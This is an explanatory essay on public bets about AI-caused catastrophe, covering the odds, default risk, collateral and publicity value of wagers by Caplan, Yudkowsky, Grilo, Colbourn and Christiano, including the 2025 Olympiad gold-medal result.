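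So even a pessimist who is certain of doom might turn down Caplan's terms because a bank offers better ones. The objection is weaker for someone without good credit. Few lenders would offer a 13-year loan at 5.5 percent above inflation with no collateral and no monthly payments, and a pessimist who can't get such a loan elsewhere has to consider whether the world will last until the repayment date. Hardly anyone would compare lenders for a loan of 100 dollars, though.

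Historical data supported Caplan's confidence about interest rates. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note that real rates in the data they used had never gone above 5 percent. But they argue that the prospect of AI transforming the economy would raise real rates whether or not the AI was aligned. By one of their calculations, if people knew that growth would rise from 2 to 30 percent a year, real rates would rise from 3 to 31 percent. At 31 percent, savings more than double in three years. If a benign AI boom like that began in 2027, Caplan would win the bet but have less money than if he had invested his 100 dollars at those rates. The bet works out best for him if AI neither ends the world nor changes the economy very much.

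### Why Yudkowsky made the bet

Sumner did see a point in the bet if it was about two prominent intellectuals putting their predictions on record. Yudkowsky gave a stranger explanation in the same comment thread. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not win its match against the champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Both times he had been on the same side as the superforecasters, a group of unusually accurate forecasters identified by the Good Judgment Project. Caplan had kept winning. Yudkowsky therefore proposed to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets, and his own for losing them, by betting that AI would destroy the world.

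Yudkowsky had the joke written into the terms, which required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky "strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed" and was trying to use Caplan's winning record to prevent its destruction. One reader took the idea half seriously and suggested that 100 dollars was cheap insurance if there was any chance that Caplan's bets influenced events.

Yudkowsky warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part, so readers should not treat it as his considered forecast. He did allow them to infer that, when he jokingly imagined what he could get out of Caplan's luck, he felt intuitively that the world surviving until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. This suggests that he took an early catastrophe seriously, but it is hard to turn the remark into a probability.

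The sums are also so small that someone who thought extinction unlikely could still take the bet. Suppose Yudkowsky gave extinction by 2030 only a 5 percent chance and could earn 2 percent a year on his money. He would expect to repay 190 dollars on average, while Caplan's payment would have grown to 129 dollars. His expected loss would be about 61 dollars, due in 2030, and many people would pay that for a good joke and publicity for a danger they want others to worry about. A reader named Silas Barta complained that the sums were trivial relative to income over the life of the bet, so betting them was not a costly way to signal sincerity.

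Caplan told 80,000 Hours that Yudkowsky was "quite confident" that hostile AI would arrive by January 1, 2030, but neither the price of the bet nor Yudkowsky's own comment supports that. There is plenty of other evidence that Yudkowsky sincerely fears AI, including his many years of work on the problem, and the 100 dollars adds almost nothing to it.

The bet is no better as evidence against pessimists who haven't made one. Caplan announced a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), and remarked that none of Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples" had tried to make the bet in the intervening years. But a pessimist could have ignored the offer because a bank loan was cheaper, because 100 dollars wasn't worth the trouble, or because they expected the catastrophe after 2030.

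### A date and p(doom)

People who argue about AI risk often summarize their views with p(doom), their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent). They often don't say by what date. Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet is about doom by 2030, and if two people disagree, the one with the higher p(doom) may still give a lower chance of doom by then.

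Suppose Anna has a p(doom) of 95 percent but expects AGI to take decades, so she gives a catastrophe before 2030 only a 10 percent chance. Ben has a p(doom) of 40 percent. He expects AGI very soon and thinks humanity will be safe if it survives the next few years, so all of his 40 percent falls before 2030. If both can earn 2 percent, the break-even probability is about 35 percent for each. Ben should accept the bet and Anna should decline, even though her p(doom) is much higher. One of Caplan's readers held a milder version of Anna's view. He thought runaway progress in AI could plausibly lead to doomsday, but that Caplan would win because such progress was unlikely before 2030.

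Someone who bets on a catastrophe before 2030 in order to make money reveals a minimum for their p(doom), which also includes later catastrophes. Refusing the bet doesn't reveal a maximum, because the person may expect a catastrophe after 2030. To learn how high Anna's p(doom) is, a challenger would have to offer her bets with later and later dates, and she would be less and less likely to live to see them settled.

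The result in 2030 will have the same limitation. If people are still alive then, Caplan will win 200 dollars from Yudkowsky, and Ben will have to give up his pessimism, because he thought the danger would be over by that date. Anna, however, gave doom a 10 percent chance of happening before 2030 and an 85 percent chance of happening after it. Surviving until 2030 would lower her p(doom) from 95 percent to 85/90, or about 94 percent, a drop of less than one percentage point.

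### The 2008 bet

Yudkowsky had already made a bet with no date. In December 2008, he published *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, part of a long argument that an AI might improve itself from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. A commenter using the name Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without any attention to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's term for making an AI safe, and that the world would not end. He added that he looked forward to hearing Yudkowsky's excuses.

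Yudkowsky asked whether Unknown expected money to be worth anything to him in that situation. If so, Yudkowsky offered to take $10 now and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if it came about. Unknown mailed him the cash and a way to prove later that he had sent it. In 2017 a reader of Caplan's announcement wrote that he was the one who had paid. LessWrong's registry lists the wager under "Bets decided eventually."

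Yudkowsky pays only if such an AI arrives and the world survives it, so he keeps the 10 dollars if nobody ever builds one. Ignoring interest, he can expect to profit if he thinks the chance of both is below 1 percent. How pessimistic he must have been about survival therefore depends on how likely he thought the AI was. If he gave it a 50 percent chance of ever arriving, he must have put humanity's chance of surviving it below 2 percent. If he gave it only 10 percent, a survival chance of just under 10 percent would have been low enough.

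Waiting loosens these limits somewhat. At 2 percent a year, 10 dollars grows to about 18 over 30 years, so if the payment came due then, Yudkowsky could give the scenario up to a 1.8 percent chance and still break even. His question about the value of money matters more. If superintelligence made people so rich that a dollar was worth only a tenth as much to them, paying 1,000 dollars would feel like paying 100 does now. Yudkowsky could then accept the bet while giving the scenario nearly a 10 percent chance, and Unknown would need to give it more than 10 percent to expect a profit.

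Even so, this bet comes closer than the 2017 one to Yudkowsky's central claim, which is about what a superintelligence would do if nobody had made it safe. Anna and Ben could discuss it without first agreeing on a decade. But its terms are much vaguer. Unknown proposed that the AI should be clearly more intelligent than any human, and that the world should last a week after it arrived. Another reader wondered how he would prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness. Any developer with a safety team would presumably deny having done so.

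Unknown still thought Yudkowsky was overconfident and would lose the bet. But he was surprised that Yudkowsky had been willing to bet at all, and said this had moved him toward Yudkowsky's position by "a very small amount."

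## Grilo and Colbourn's bet and the risk of not being repaid

Caplan risked only $100 on Yudkowsky's promise to pay him in 2030, so he had little reason to worry about not being repaid. In June 2024, two members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, made a prepaid bet about a hundred times as large.

One of them, Vasco Grilo, explained in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) that 78 percent of his donations so far had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. He had come to doubt the value of that work and now wanted to help farmed animals. A bet against someone very worried about AI would give him more to donate. He thought first of Greg Colbourn, who invests in start-ups and cryptocurrency. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom at 90 percent once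 AGI arrived. Grilo guessed that the annual risk of human extinction was about one in ten million.

Grilo sent 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay 20,000 euros in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. Grilo can take the money himself or name an organization to receive it. He preferred to name an organization because he would otherwise lose 10 percent in tax, and at the time he chose The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

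### What each man needed to believe

Grilo keeps his savings in a global stock fund, and he noted that global stocks returned about 5 percent a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022. He counted 3.67 years until the repayment. Left in the fund, each euro would grow to

1.05^3.67 ≈ 1.20 euros,

while Colbourn's promise was worth 2 euros if he kept it. Grilo therefore needed to expect at least 1.20/2, or 60 percent, of the money to arrive. From what he knew of Colbourn, he expected about 90 percent.

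That 60 percent is the minimum chance of being paid after allowing for both extinction and default. Because Grilo thought extinction almost impossible, he could accept nearly a 40 percent chance that Colbourn wouldn't pay. A skeptic who gave extinction by 2028 a 20 percent chance would need to be at least 75 percent sure of being paid if the world survived.

If Colbourn could also earn 5 percent, the formula for Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet gives him a break-even probability of about 40 percent. If he could earn nothing, it gives 50 percent. His 90 percent estimate applies only once AGI exists, so it can't be compared directly with these figures. For his overall chance of extinction by the end of 2027 to reach 40 percent, he would have to think there was about a 45 percent chance of AGI arriving early enough to kill everyone by then. In the comments under Grilo's post, Colbourn said he was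 about 50 percent sure he would never have to repay. Grilo reported that Colbourn's median date for human extinction fell slightly after January 2028, which puts his probability of extinction by then just under 50 percent. The terms were therefore close to break-even for him, and he said he would have been more comfortable with a five-year bet.

In 2026, Caplan paid Colbourn 250 dollars in return for 500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Doubling his money in slightly less than four years would give Caplan a return of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 21 percent on Grilo's terms and 5.5 percent for the 2017 bet. Caplan called the new bet a much better deal for himself, but thought pessimists should like it too, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. If he could otherwise earn 2 percent a year and ignored the chance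 of extinction, the bet would be the better investment as long as Colbourn was at least 54 percent likely to pay.

### Keep the money or spend it

Paying a pessimist in advance helps them only if they use the money before the catastrophe. But if they spend it, they may be unable to repay, and if they set aside 20,000 euros for repayment in 2028, they give up the use of 20,000 euros to gain the use of 10,000.

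Yudkowsky seems to have made this objection to Colbourn on X. A commenter under Grilo's post who had read the exchange said Yudkowsky argued that the bet offered no obvious financial gain if Colbourn locked up what he would owe. A second commenter, also citing Yudkowsky, told Colbourn he would do better to give PauseAI the money himself than to lock up twice as much and never see it again. Colbourn wasn't persuaded and complained that Yudkowsky hadn't answered his final question. Yudkowsky's own bet with Caplan has the same structure, though few people would need to set money aside to cover a $200 debt.

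A commenter, Sasha, worried about the opposite case, a pessimist who spends everything. Sasha argued that someone who expects the world to end in under four years has little to fear from a bad reputation afterwards, and that it seems crazy for them not to spend the money if they think it could help prevent the catastrophe. Sasha admitted that this made it irrational for anyone to accept such a bet with Sasha. A reader commenting on Caplan's 2017 announcement had already suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his devotion to the idea that AI threatens humanity.

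The risk of not being repaid in a prepaid bet tends to rise with the pessimist's sincerity, because someone who is sure of doom has the least reason to save money for 2028. A skeptic who is certain that the world will survive can still turn down the bet for this reason.

Colbourn's answer was partly moral. He said the world was "maybe 60% doomed", but that even at 90% he would reject Sasha's reasoning, because people who use up shared resources for short-term gain were creating the danger. He wrote that only an "immoral sociopath" would ignore the disgrace of not honoring the bet.

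People with future earnings can escape the dilemma more easily. A doctor who expects to save 20,000 euros from her salary in 2027 can spend 10,000 now and repay it from wages she would never earn if the world ended first. Colbourn has a small, irregular rental income and substantial investments, so he would mostly repay from wealth he already had.

### Would a donation have been better?

Colbourn wanted the money early mainly because he thought 10,000 dollars would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than 19,000 would at the end of 2027. That is sensible if he expects the decisive years to come soon, but it is a reason to give PauseAI money early, which he could have done without betting against Grilo.

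Suppose Colbourn has 20,000 euros invested, which will grow by a factor of G after inflation by January 2028. If he makes the bet, PauseAI gets Grilo's 10,000 euros, and Colbourn is left with 20,000G − 20,000 euros if the world survives. If he instead donates 10,000 euros of his own, PauseAI gets the same amount and he is left with 10,000G euros. The bet leaves him richer only if G exceeds 2. If the world ends, his money is useless to him either way. So as long as he intends to repay, the choice between betting and donating doesn't depend on how likely he thinks doom is.

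Repayment depends on Colbourn's investments, which he expected to more than double if the world survived. He said it would be enough for one in ten of his start-ups to take off, or for cryptocurrency to more than double again. To double by January 2028, his investments would have to return about 21 percent a year after inflation, four times what Grilo expected from stocks.

Even if Colbourn was right about the average, he could easily do worse. Suppose his 20,000 euros had a one in ten chance of growing fifteenfold and otherwise shrank to 12,000. G would average 2.04, so the bet would beat the donation on average, but nine times in ten he would owe 20,000 euros and have 12,000 to pay it with. Grilo would then depend on Colbourn's other assets. Colbourn had said that in the worst case he could sell a house he rented out.

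### Would a loan have been cheaper?

Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, called it a bad bet because Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI, and paid back about 15,000 after four years. According to the blog post *Doom loans*, banks already offer loans that, like the bet, require no payment until the last day.

Colbourn had considered this before making the bet. In a message from April 2024, quoted in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he said that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He had tried and failed to get a mortgage, and complained that lenders don't care if you have "millions in assets". He could borrow against his cryptocurrency through an automated lending service called Aave, which was charging about 10 percent, but he feared the rate might rise above 15 percent.

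Over the 3.67 years of the bet, a loan of 10,000 euros would grow to about 14,200 at 10 percent annual interest and about 16,700 at 15 percent. Grilo's terms cost 20,000 plus inflation, so the crypto loan was clearly cheaper even at the higher rate. It was also riskier, because Colbourn would have had to hand over cryptocurrency worth more than the loan, trust the service to keep it safe, and accept that a fall in prices could force a sale. Grilo asked for no security, which accounts for some of the extra cost, and Colbourn also valued the publicity.

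Grilo replied that a pessimist who can get cheaper bank loans should keep borrowing until the next loan costs as much as the bet, and then take the bet too. He is right about the arithmetic. A cheaper loan explains why someone prefers borrowing to betting, but not why they do neither.

### Collateral and contracts

Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 but had trouble finding a way to guarantee that he would pay. One commenter was interested in betting up to $10,000 if Colbourn secured the debt against something like a building. Colbourn was willing to pledge his house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that a court would not enforce the contract.

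He also considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the bet is over. Both sides would have to trust that party, and the money would be tied up. A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out automatically, would have to hold much more than the amount owed in case prices crashed. Colbourn would have to lock up 40,000 euros' worth to guarantee 20,000 euros if the price halved.

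Escrow and smart contracts protect the skeptic by locking up money that the pessimist wanted to spend. A house is more promising as collateral because its owner can keep renting it out and may not have planned to sell it anyway. It is therefore especially unfortunate that enforcement is in doubt.

In March 2025, a forum member using the name bruce published a possible way around the problem in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (2025). Bruce had given 5,000 dollars to PauseAI US, and in return Colbourn had promised to pay 3,125 dollars in July 2026 and 4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion people were alive on that date. The return is roughly 20 percent a year, about the same as Grilo's. A deed is a formal document that can bind a person to make a gift even when they get nothing in exchange, and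 a conditional gift may have a better chance in court than a wager. But bruce isn't a lawyer and warned that the wording guaranteed nothing. A judge could still decide that two linked gifts amount to a bet or a loan.

Splitting the repayment in two helps protect the donor even if the document proves worthless. If Colbourn makes the first payment, the donor will have recovered more than 60 percent of the original 5,000 dollars. If he doesn't, the donor finds out 18 months before the larger payment is due. The population clause shifts the risk of a partial catastrophe to the donor. If AI killed 90 percent of humanity, Colbourn would owe nothing, but under Caplan's terms he would still have to pay.

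Grilo relied on trust, with only an informal signature from each man in the post. Grilo thought Colbourn's altruistic motives made payment more likely. He had considered that Colbourn might keep the money to spend on reducing AI risk, but he expected the danger to look much the same in 2028 as in 2024, leaving Colbourn no more desperate. Colbourn preferred to stake his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved.

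### A climate bet that the losers did not pay

James Annan, a British climate scientist then working in Japan, had also relied on reputation. In 2005 he offered to bet $10,000 that the Earth would keep warming. *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (Waldman, 2018) reports that seven prominent critics of climate science refused. Annan said one of them, the physicist Richard Lindzen, would bet only at 50 to 1, risking $200 to win $10,000. Those odds would have been fair to Lindzen if he thought the chance of cooling was about 2 percent.

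Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, did accept. The bet compared average global temperatures in 2012–2017 with those in 1998–2003, and DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) reported that both sides had agreed to use US government temperature data. The later period was warmer. In October 2018, Annan announced that he had won and that the Russians would not pay. He told Waldman that Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet for 100,000 dollars instead, which Annan declined because he didn't expect to be paid. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2021) reported that the Russians still hadn't paid and had stopped answering email.

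These accounts come from Annan and his colleagues. Neither Russian answered Waldman's questions, so their reasons are unclear, but nobody seems to have claimed that they paid.

Annan wrote on his blog that this "settlement risk" had been the biggest uncertainty from the start, and that he had hoped the physicists would value their professional reputations more than the money. They probably had little to lose among their own colleagues by defaulting on a foreign critic. Colbourn and Grilo, however, belong to the same small community, where others would quickly learn of a default. Some losers pay even when the bet is embarrassing. Waldman recalls that the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted disaster from overpopulation, lost a ten-year bet on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon and sent him a check for $576.07.

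The possibility of default also makes it harder to learn from people who accept. Someone who never means to pay has a break-even probability of zero and can profitably accept a bet at any odds. Annan took the refusals as proof that his critics "didn't believe what they were saying", but the two people who accepted didn't pay him. The risk of default puts honest people at a disadvantage. Scott Sumner, who doesn't trust strangers to pay, wrote on Econlib that such bets favor them because he is certain to pay.

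### Betting for publicity

Colbourn made the bet mainly to show how serious he was about the danger. "The major motivation is signalling," he wrote in the comments. He had originally hoped for an opponent from e/acc, a loose movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, because he thought a bet against someone who broadly shared his values would mean less. He also thought a small sum would attract little notice, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet.

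One commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when it loses money on average and the bettor hopes to make up the loss in publicity for a cause. Another agreed that this makes bets a worse guide to what people think. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, because he put the chance of never repaying at 50 percent and hoped his investments would do well.

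The first critic's "even more hilariously unsound" example was the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan's 2023 bet that Bitcoin would reach a million dollars within 90 days. He conceded it that spring. Onlookers could not tell from the bet alone whether he expected that price or wanted the attention.

Publicity can explain much of someone's willingness to accept a bet the size of Grilo's. At a 5 percent return, Colbourn's break-even probability was about 40 percent. If the publicity was worth another 5,000 euros to him by 2028, that falls to about 15 percent, and if it was worth a little over 8,000, he could have accepted even if he thought extinction was impossible. Valuing early donations highly also lowers the break-even probability. If 10,000 euros for PauseAI in 2024 is worth at least 19,000 at the end of 2027, the break-even probability is 5 percent or less, although he presumably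 values early money so highly because he thinks the danger is close. The bet is good evidence that he cares about the cause, as a donation of several thousand euros would also have been, but it doesn't show that he put the probability of extinction by 2028 at 40 percent or more.

Colbourn was right that larger sums are more convincing, because publicity doesn't grow in proportion to the stake. If someone had sent him 250,000 euros on Grilo's terms, publicity worth 8,000 euros would have lowered his break-even probability only from about 40 percent to 39. But he would then have owed half a million euros, and few skeptics would accept his reputation as security for that much.

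## Christiano and Yudkowsky's search for something to bet on

Grilo and Colbourn disagreed about a question that will be settled in January 2028. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent months in 2021 looking for a question like that and had great trouble finding one. Both men work on making advanced AI safe and think it could kill everyone, but they disagreed about how much warning people would get.

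Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful, with large, visible economic effects for years before any system was powerful enough to take over. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff (a sudden leap to overwhelmingly powerful AI).

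### What they rejected

On September 14, 2021, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events would surprise people like Christiano, without predicting any events himself. Christiano offered to bet on what would happen by 2025. The two then spent about two hours in an online chat looking for terms, and later published the transcript.

One candidate was Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant. Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He suggested that Christiano could bet on steady growth while he took "literally anything else". Christiano replied that only a big jump would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, and a flop would not, so the bet had to be about whether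 income passed some figure. They couldn't agree on how to measure a jump, and Yudkowsky worried that competition might hold income down however useful the product became.

Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies that profit from AI, because competitors would force down its prices. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast. He thought readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the stock market, but Christiano would be beating investors rather than him.

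Christiano proposed betting on whether the world economy would have a year of 10 percent growth before doom, compared with the usual 3 or 4 percent. He thought this was very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. But Christiano immediately saw that "you don't get to win until doom," as he told Yudkowsky, which was a problem with the bet.

Yudkowsky asked whether anything that favored his view could happen earlier. Christiano suggested a sudden jump in an area where people had already invested heavily, but he doubted that Yudkowsky expected many such jumps. Both said they would care about being proved right even six months before the end.

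The search went on through the autumn. On September 20, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about how big a jump the Go program AlphaGo had been, and Christiano and Yudkowsky were still comparing evidence on November 3. In comments under the published transcripts, they considered bets on machine translation and romantic chatbots. Christiano guessed machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that this would typically double each year rather than grow tenfold. Yudkowsky said many more people might suddenly start using it without anyone earning much from them.

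### Doubling the world economy

They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions too. Christiano reported in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they found no clean disagreements of this kind that "would resolve before the end of days."

In a comment on that post, Yudkowsky listed three things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until after humanity had faced the danger. Only the doubling was close to what he predicted himself. To double in four years, the economy would have to grow about 19 percent a year. At 3 or 4 percent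 a year, doubling takes about 20 years.

If they had bet on the doubling with no deadline, Christiano would have won as soon as it happened. Yudkowsky could have won only when the world ended, because until then the doubling might still have happened.

A deadline doesn't help much. If the bet ran until 2045, Yudkowsky could also win because AI had advanced too slowly to double the economy by then. Such a win wouldn't be evidence for a sudden catastrophe, and he would have waited more than twenty years for it.

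Christiano tried to bring the payout forward by suggesting that Yudkowsky should win once it looked like the end would come before four more years of progress, for example if the economy grew by 50 percent in a year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. He admitted that paying out right before the end under fairly arbitrary conditions was unsatisfying. His example also fits Yudkowsky's view badly, because in the future Yudkowsky thought most likely, growth would stay normal until everyone died.

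A prepaid bet like Caplan's would have given Yudkowsky money in time to use it. But he and Christiano wanted to show other people whose forecasts to trust, and people can't give Yudkowsky that trust in advance and take it back if the economy doubles.

### A gold medal by 2025

They eventually found a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems in total. A gold medal usually takes five complete solutions, though in some years four are enough.

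In the November comments, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 4 percent. A reader mentioned that the forecasting website Metaculus put it at about 8 percent. Yudkowsky doubled that and said "at least 16%." Christiano then read ten past contests and found them easier for a machine than he had expected. Four still looked out of reach, but he could imagine a very good program winning gold at the other six. He raised his estimate for gold to 8 percent and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as the sixth in most years, at 4 percent.

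They also had to agree on the bet's wording. An existing research challenge with the same goal required developers to release their program publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky didn't want to predict whether anyone would do that, and Christiano didn't care, so they dropped the requirement. Their wording required an AI built before the contest to reach gold, not just silver, under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025.

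Christiano published the terms in early 2022. One reader, who would have taken Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, thought that most deep learning researchers would give a probability higher than 16 percent. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more unusual view. If people with very different theories of AI would all bet on a gold medal, then a gold medal is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory in particular.

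### Paying in credit

Instead of money, Christiano and Yudkowsky staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight people should give one man's forecasts compared with the other's.

Yudkowsky's forecast made a gold medal twice as probable as Christiano's did, since 0.16/0.08 = 2. If an AI won gold, a listener who had trusted them equally would therefore trust Yudkowsky twice as much. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so a factor of 2 is one bit. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be

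(1 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1

in Christiano's favor, which is about an eighth of a bit.

This works much like a bet for money. If each man started with 1,000 points of credit, Christiano would lose 333 points to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and gain about 45 from him if none did. Yudkowsky would therefore break even if the chance of a gold medal was 12 percent, which is halfway between their forecasts, so both men could expect to gain.

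Christiano would have had to win almost eight bets like this to earn as much credit as Yudkowsky could earn from one. The odds were fair, because Christiano thought he was very likely to win, but they meant a single win would do little for his reputation. He said he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets.

Scoring in credit also required Yudkowsky to name an exact figure. "At least 16%" could mean 16% or 60%, and a forecaster who leaves the figure open can claim afterwards to have been nearly certain. Christiano invited him to go higher if he wanted to gain more than one bit. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained about 1.9 bits from a gold medal but lost about 0.4 bits to Christiano without one. After an email exchange, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

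Credit doesn't have to be set aside for four years, and it is useful even to people who don't need money. But its value depends on how much of it listeners choose to give. One reader objected that trusting Yudkowsky twice as much would be far too big a change, since neither man had put much effort into the question. That reader would have adjusted by more like 5 percent. Christiano mostly agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, which is imperfect evidence about whose theory of AI is right. He moved the advice about doubling to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

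### The 2025 result

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, which was exactly enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's proofs.

Readers had been following the bet on Manifold, a prediction website that uses play money. Before the results came out, a commenter on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gave terms for conceding or claiming victory, based on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The AI could draft many proofs of a result but had to choose one to submit. The market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming," according to a comment under Christiano's original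 post.

Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. So his more confident prediction, that no AI would solve the hardest problem, was correct that year. Yudkowsky gave him no credit for it because their bet covered only the medal.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little about progress in AI because the problems were an unusual mix. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25. He rated the sixth 50, which he calls "brutal". An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and since 2000 only one other has had five or more problems rated 25 or below.

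AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, solved four of the six problems in 2024, including one rated 40. In May 2025, another Google model solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest. The sixth problem in 2025 was so hard that failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did credit the new models with reliability, because they could submit only one answer to each problem and their five proofs had no logical gaps.

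Yudkowsky's win still counts despite this criticism. Epoch AI was asking what the July results added to what people knew in June 2025, a year after AlphaProof had reached the silver-medal standard, whereas the bet compared the result with what Christiano and Yudkowsky had expected in early 2022. But the unusual mix of problems may have decided who won. If there had been two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four and missed gold, and Christiano would have gained an eighth of a bit even though AI was just as capable.

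Christiano had said in advance how losing would change his views. He would raise his credence in transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25 percent to around 40. He would also raise his credence in a sudden takeoff from about 30 percent to 50, because a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on how hard people try than on smooth improvement as models get bigger. And he would suspect that his forecasts in general were too narrow. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, as happened, his views would shift in the same direction, but less.

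Christiano also said that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in programs that prove theorems. A surprise there would therefore be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth where many companies compete, which was a large part of his dispute with Yudkowsky. Given this, it is a little odd that he planned such a big change in his probability of sudden takeoff, from 30 percent to 50, which more than doubles the odds. When the result came in, one reader admitted to having lost track of what the disagreement was about.

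### When near-term agreement excuses a refusal

Yudkowsky explained the shortage of bets by saying that he expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth until the end. Both would therefore predict the next few years by extending current trends.

If Christiano and Yudkowsky do agree about those years, they have nothing to bet on in that period. Turning down a bet on next year's growth is then no evidence that someone's fear of a sudden catastrophe in the 2030s is insincere.

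If two people say they can't find a bet because they agree about the near future, others can check this only if both publish their forecasts. Christiano said he would bet with Yudkowsky on anything to do with AI, science or technology, and let him choose the question. He accepted that they might agree about the next few years, but wrote that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim five years later that the world had looked the way he said it would. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano could publish his own five-year forecast and get the credit if he was right, without waiting for an opponent. That would show whether Christiano was accurate, but people would need forecasts from both to learn which of them was more accurate.

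Someone who says that anything could happen disagrees with a person who makes a definite forecast. Suppose Christiano gave Codex a 70 percent chance of steady growth, 20 percent of stagnation and 10 percent of a sudden leap, while Yudkowsky had no idea and gave each a third. If each staked $100, with Christiano betting on steady growth and Yudkowsky against it, Christiano would expect to gain $40 and Yudkowsky about $33. A person who thinks the future is hard to predict can make money from overconfident forecasters without knowing what the surprise will be. Yudkowsky's offer to bet on anything except steady growth was a bet of this kind.

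Each person could fairly test the excuse that they agree about the next few years by writing down probabilities for ten questions about that period before seeing the other's answers. If the answers match, the excuse is sound. If one person won't write any, there is no reason to believe they agree, and that person can later claim almost any outcome as support. Yudkowsky was slow to give numbers, but he gave one on a question where he could lose.

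The time a search takes is a better excuse for most people. Yudkowsky and Christiano needed several conversations over several months to find a single bet, and each could expect to gain only about a twentieth of a bit from it by their own forecasts. Someone who knows how little a search is likely to produce can reasonably decline to start one, though writing down ten probabilities instead would take only an afternoon.

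### Skeptics and concerned experts look for a crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much more organized search, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

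The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the main question.

For a question to be a good crux, people must be unsure of the answer and must care what it is. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance and some reassuring event by 2030 a 20 percent chance. She will lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2 percent if the event happens and raise it to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. Her estimate today has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was about this informative or more so.

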